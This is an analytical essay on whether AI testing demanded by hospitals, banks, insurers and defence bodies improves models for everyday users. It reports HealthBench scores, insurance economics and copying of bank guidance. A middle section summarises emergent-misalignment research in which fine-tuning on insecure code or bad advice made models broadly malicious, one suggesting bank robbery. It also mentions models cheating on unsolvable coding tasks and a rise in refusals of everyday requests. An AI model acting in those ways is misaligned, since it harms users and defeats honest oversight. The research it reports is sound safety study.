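Rules that concern neither the model nor its use may sometimes work best. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the steps that lead to a harm and finding where it is easiest to stop. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice, so checks on the sale of dangerous materials can help whichever model gave the advice, even an open-weight one that its developer cannot recall. Hacking can be stopped at fewer points because an attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection. The main one is the victim's own defences, which bank supervisors have been trying to improve.

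The EU's new ban on intimate images combines the two approaches. It names a specific harm, as Wang and colleagues recommend, but it also applies to a general-purpose image generator whose maker never intended that use. The maker breaks the law if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it lacks adequate safeguards. The paper had suggested a rule of this kind because the images cause harm immediately and are hard to remove afterwards. A similar rule for hacking would need agreement on which safeguards are adequate, rather than a computing threshold. Judging the safeguards on an agent that can find new ways around them is much harder than judging a filter on pictures.

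## Whether sector testing improves AI used elsewhere

The EU and state laws for frontier developers cover only a few companies. People who use AI outside regulated sectors may still benefit from the tests that banks, hospitals and armed forces demand, if the resulting improvements spread to the AI they use. This could happen in three ways.

| Route | How it would work | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
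| Shared model | A developer fixes a fault for a demanding customer, and everyone who uses the model gets the fix | A dated complaint or failed test, a change to the model itself, and better results for other users afterwards |
| Shared supplier or insurer | A company with regulated and unregulated clients holds them all to one standard | The same conditions in both kinds of contract, and clients who test because of them |
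| Copying | Firms or lawmakers outside the sector adopt its method | Documents that trace the method to the sector, and tests that people actually run |

Each route also needs a comparison with what would have happened anyway. If a hospital reports a fault in May and the developer fixes it in June, the developer may have been responding to ordinary users who complained in April.

Many faults that regulated companies find never lead to a change in the shared model. A bank that catches its AI lending agent promising loan approval will probably just rewrite the agent's instructions. Someone using the same model at home benefits only if the bank also tells the developer and the developer changes the model for everyone.

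### Health scores and the model free users get

Health offers some of the best public evidence on shared models, because OpenAI publishes scores on the same health tests for the models that free and paying users get. Its first such test, HealthBench (2025), has 5,000 realistic scenarios in 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, with about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A criterion might give credit for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Another model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, notes that HealthBench relies on this single automated grader and doesn't cover Chinese medical guidelines.

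HealthBench Professional followed in 2026. It contains 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses, and that OpenAI deliberately included additional hard conversations. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday answers are wrong.

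Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 with answers that averaged 2,775 characters, so its adjusted score was

$$40.7 - 1.47 \times \frac{2775 - 2000}{500} \approx 38.4$$

The adjusted scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

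| Model | Who got it in ChatGPT | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Free users, from March 2026 | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Free users, from May 2026 | 51.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Free users, from August 2026 | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plus and Pro subscribers, from August 2026 | 55.0 | 54.0 |

Free users got a better model as measured by HealthBench Professional, but part of the gain only made up for an earlier decline, since the older GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 37.6. The August release also helped subscribers much more. Their model, Sol, scored 15.6 points above GPT-5.5 Instant, while the free model, Luna, scored 5.7 points above it.

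The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* objected that free users had lost all access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that free users had gained capabilities and lost none. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), they also got unlimited text chats and a button that makes the model think longer about hard questions.

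OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and that researchers turned their feedback into grading criteria. It also reports that the share of health responses with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. That figure comes from real conversations, which makes it more relevant to ordinary users than a benchmark score. But OpenAI's own monitors produced it, and a percentage fall means little without the starting rate.

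It is less clear that a regulated sector caused any of this. The FDA doesn't review ChatGPT, so OpenAI ran these tests by choice. Hospitals that buy its healthcare products may have pushed for better answers, but OpenAI had enough reason to improve them anyway, since more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. So although the scores are good evidence that health testing can improve a public model, they are weak evidence that rules for hospitals or device makers do so.

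The health gains also came with losses elsewhere. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on deliberately difficult requests for gore (0.703 against 0.867, where 1 is best) and for sexual content (0.806 against 0.857). OpenAI uses a separate filter to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users. GPT-5.6 Sol, which improved greatly on health, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

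### How bad advice in one field spreads to others

A series of experiments suggests that training in one field can affect behaviour in others. The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

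In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer in each field and tested them with 44 questions. Copies trained on correct answers behaved normally. Those trained on wrong answers became misaligned to a similar degree whatever the field, and more so than copies trained on insecure code. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

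About ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so some of the medically trained model's misbehaviour may have been the bad medical advice it had just learned. The car-maintenance result is more convincing because hardly any of the questions were close to that subject.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers in the health data were subtly wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of the code data. They think the model had learned to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, from its original training text, and that training on bad advice of any kind makes the malicious ones more prominent. They found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

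The rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked as interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Chua and colleagues, using medical data, found a rate of about 42% in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and between 0% and 9% in an 8-billion-parameter version. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports these figures along with the results of a much larger study, in which Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code. Only two models became misaligned both times they were fine-tuned, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

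Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping training early prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Early stopping worked somewhat less well with medical data, where it kept models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of other remedies, none of which completely confined the bad behaviour to its original subject.

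The form of the examples seems to matter as well as the subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal changes that different training sets cause, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction of change and 0 means no relation. In the Olmo model, bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. The medical and financial examples are both conversations in which somebody asks for help, and this shared format may explain more of the similarity than any overlap in subject.

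Whether fine-tuning affects AI used elsewhere depends partly on who does it. A hospital that accidentally trains its own copy of a model on bad advice damages only that copy, whereas a developer that makes the same mistake with its main model could affect everyone who uses it.

### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Sector testing seems to improve AI used elsewhere, at least for some kinds of good behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, compared two models given the same amount of training. For one of them, the researchers replaced 5% of the usual training data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and significantly worse on one. In a test with coding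 tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a big improvement but still a poor result.

Two smaller results support the same conclusion. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on well-behaved answers made it safer even in categories left out of the training. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on medical grading criteria seems to have raised scores on a general chat benchmark, though that benchmark mostly measures answer quality rather than safety.

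The effect appears to depend heavily on what the developer rewards. In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from many fields and rewarded the same good traits, and behaviour again improved widely. When they rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations, they found no significant improvement on any of the tests they checked. A hospital that demands only more accurate answers might therefore improve the model's medical answers without making it more honest about code.

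Training on many fields made the model slightly less useful to ordinary users. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model.

### Why a good health score doesn't predict other behaviour

All these experiments changed a model through training. A sector's test usually only measures a model, so a hospital can't make a chatbot more honest by testing it. The experiments would support relying on that test elsewhere only if models that did well on it also tended to behave well in other fields.

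Jagadeesh and colleagues ranked OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests of honesty, safety and similar behaviour, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The average was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but means that a typical test accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in rank on another (0.107 squared). Some pairs agreed far better. The team's own test of good traits, for example, had a correlation of 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy. A health test could be a good guide to some other behaviour, but someone would have to show that for the specific pair of tests.

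The same paper gives an example of how misleading a health test could be. The team fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already been through the training in good traits, and the other was an earlier version that had not.

| Fall in score after learning bad medical advice | Earlier version | After training in good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment test | 0.36 | 0.08 |

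A hospital that ran only HealthBench would have seen about the same damage in both models, although one had become much worse in general. The earlier version had also had less training overall, so the difference may not be due to the good traits, but the hospital would have missed it whatever its cause.

General questions can also miss a fault in a specific area, such as coding. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after learning insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. Within 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a model they had repaired with secure code.

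OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

### Insurers as a source of standards

An insurer could spread a testing standard without any regulator, because it may cover a hospital, a supermarket and an app company. If it asked all three for the same evidence before covering their AI, the supermarket would have to run tests that no law requires.

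*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains when insurers have this effect. Insurance by itself tends to make people less careful because somebody else pays for part of the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging careless clients more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the article.

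How much an insurer can add depends on why the client was careless. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million, because it can lose at most $2 billion. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $100 million of expected damage but save the developer only $10 million. An insurer that had to cover the full $20 billion could cut the premium by about $100 million in return for the precaution, which would give the developer a good reason to take it.

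On the same figures, the developer probably wouldn't buy that policy voluntarily, because it would pay around $200 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Trout therefore thinks the law should require frontier AI developers to insure, but only against catastrophic risks. A specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, would cover the few largest of these risks. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone, because it would then be checking itself.

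This would be the strongest version of the insurance route, because one standard would apply to models that companies use in every sector. The insurance would also be hard to price, because there are so few past disasters to learn from. Critics of regulation by insurance also say that insurers sometimes charge too little to win clients, or encourage clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

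Trout expects insurers to add much less for small risks and for faulty products, because customers and courts already put some pressure on the seller. A supermarket chatbot that misstates the refund policy is a typical case. Insurers may therefore do little to spread good testing to most everyday uses of AI.

Recent changes in ordinary business insurance could weaken this route further. An opinion article in American Banker reports that since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI damage has no reason to ask how a client tests its AI. The article doesn't say how many insurers use the clauses, and an exclusion might lead some companies to buy special AI cover with testing conditions.

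Suppliers have limited reasons of their own to hold every client to a high standard. According to the same article, their contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank pays $600,000 a year for a lending agent that causes $10 million of damage, the supplier would owe at most 6% of the damage. A cloud company that strengthens a data centre because of financial supervision may well protect its other customers there, but not from faults in the AI models they run.

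### Did anyone copy the banks?

The claim that companies outside banking copied the 2011 guidance on model risk is common and plausible, but unproven. The guidance was public, and its main ideas, such as a list of all models and checks by people who did not build them, would suit an insurer or an online retailer. But companies seldom publish their internal testing rules, and similar rules could have come from general auditing practice, which also relies on independent checks.

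Better evidence would come from a company that no bank supervisor oversees, whose policy cites the guidance or uses its particular terms, and whose records show that it rejected or changed models as a result. The evidence would also have to exclude firms that adopted the method because their bank customers demanded it.

Banks' use of the guidance is poor evidence of voluntary copying because, as American Banker notes, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was in effect a rule. Any company outside banking that copied it may now have stricter written instructions than the banks, whose regulators loosened theirs in April 2026.

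Lawmakers may have borrowed from finance too. The controls in the White House accord resemble a bank's, and New York put its office for frontier developers inside its financial regulator. But neither fact shows that the drafters took a particular test from banking.

GCHQ's release of Bailo, its tool for recording and reviewing AI models, is a clearer attempt to share a method. The software is open source, so any organisation can download, run and change it. Each model in Bailo has a "model card", a short document describing it. An interviewee told Karner and colleagues that documenting this information was "incredibly helpful" in a highly regulated environment.

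A police force without a standard approach could save months of work by starting with Bailo, but it would still need somebody who can judge the technical evidence, and it would have to decide what counts as good enough. If it rents a general-purpose model, much of the model card may repeat what the developer wrote. GCHQ made copying possible by publishing Bailo, but evidence of spillover would have to come from organisations that use it and have rejected or changed a model because of a review. Karner and colleagues also found that British defence and security organisations often don't know about good practice elsewhere in government, so even organisations close to GCHQ may overlook Bailo.

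### Separate versions and false comfort

A sector's demands can also leave other users no better off, or even worse off. This can happen when a company makes a separate version for the sector. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Clinicians free to verified medical professionals in the United States. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional in that product and 48.1 without it. The clinicians' version can search and cite millions of peer-reviewed sources. Since the underlying model is the same, the improvement seems to come from what OpenAI built around it, and a patient using GPT-5.4 in the ordinary app doesn't necessarily benefit.

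OpenAI continued in this direction in November 2026, when it announced "improved clinical answers" in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, for a product it sells to healthcare organisations. The Pentagon's separate Claude models are a more extreme case, because Anthropic could not see what military users typed and so had little chance to learn from their problems.

Separate versions are often sensible. A doctor may want a technical answer that would confuse a patient, and the public loses nothing when a hospital pays for an extra search tool. Separate versions do harm if the most demanding customers stop using the common version, because the developer then hears fewer expert complaints about the product everyone else uses. The published scores cannot show whether this has happened.

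The other danger is that a narrow test gives false comfort. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors rated 99.6% of the responses in 6,924 test conversations as safe and accurate. A school that wants a chatbot for anxious pupils might find that figure reassuring, although the testers were clinicians doing clinical work. American Banker's article similarly argues that a bank's committee and list of approved tools can make a risk look controlled when nobody checks whether staff follow the rules. This argument is based on experience rather than measurement, but the effect could be large.

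Suppose ten organisations plan to test the same model, and each has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault and reporting it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

If seven of them see a hospital certificate and cancel their tests, the probability falls to

$$1 - 0.7^{3} \approx 66\%$$

The certificate could be accurate about hospitals and still make it more likely that the fault reaches everyone. It would do less damage if it stated which model version the testers used, for what task and when, because the school could then see that nobody had tested the chatbot with children.
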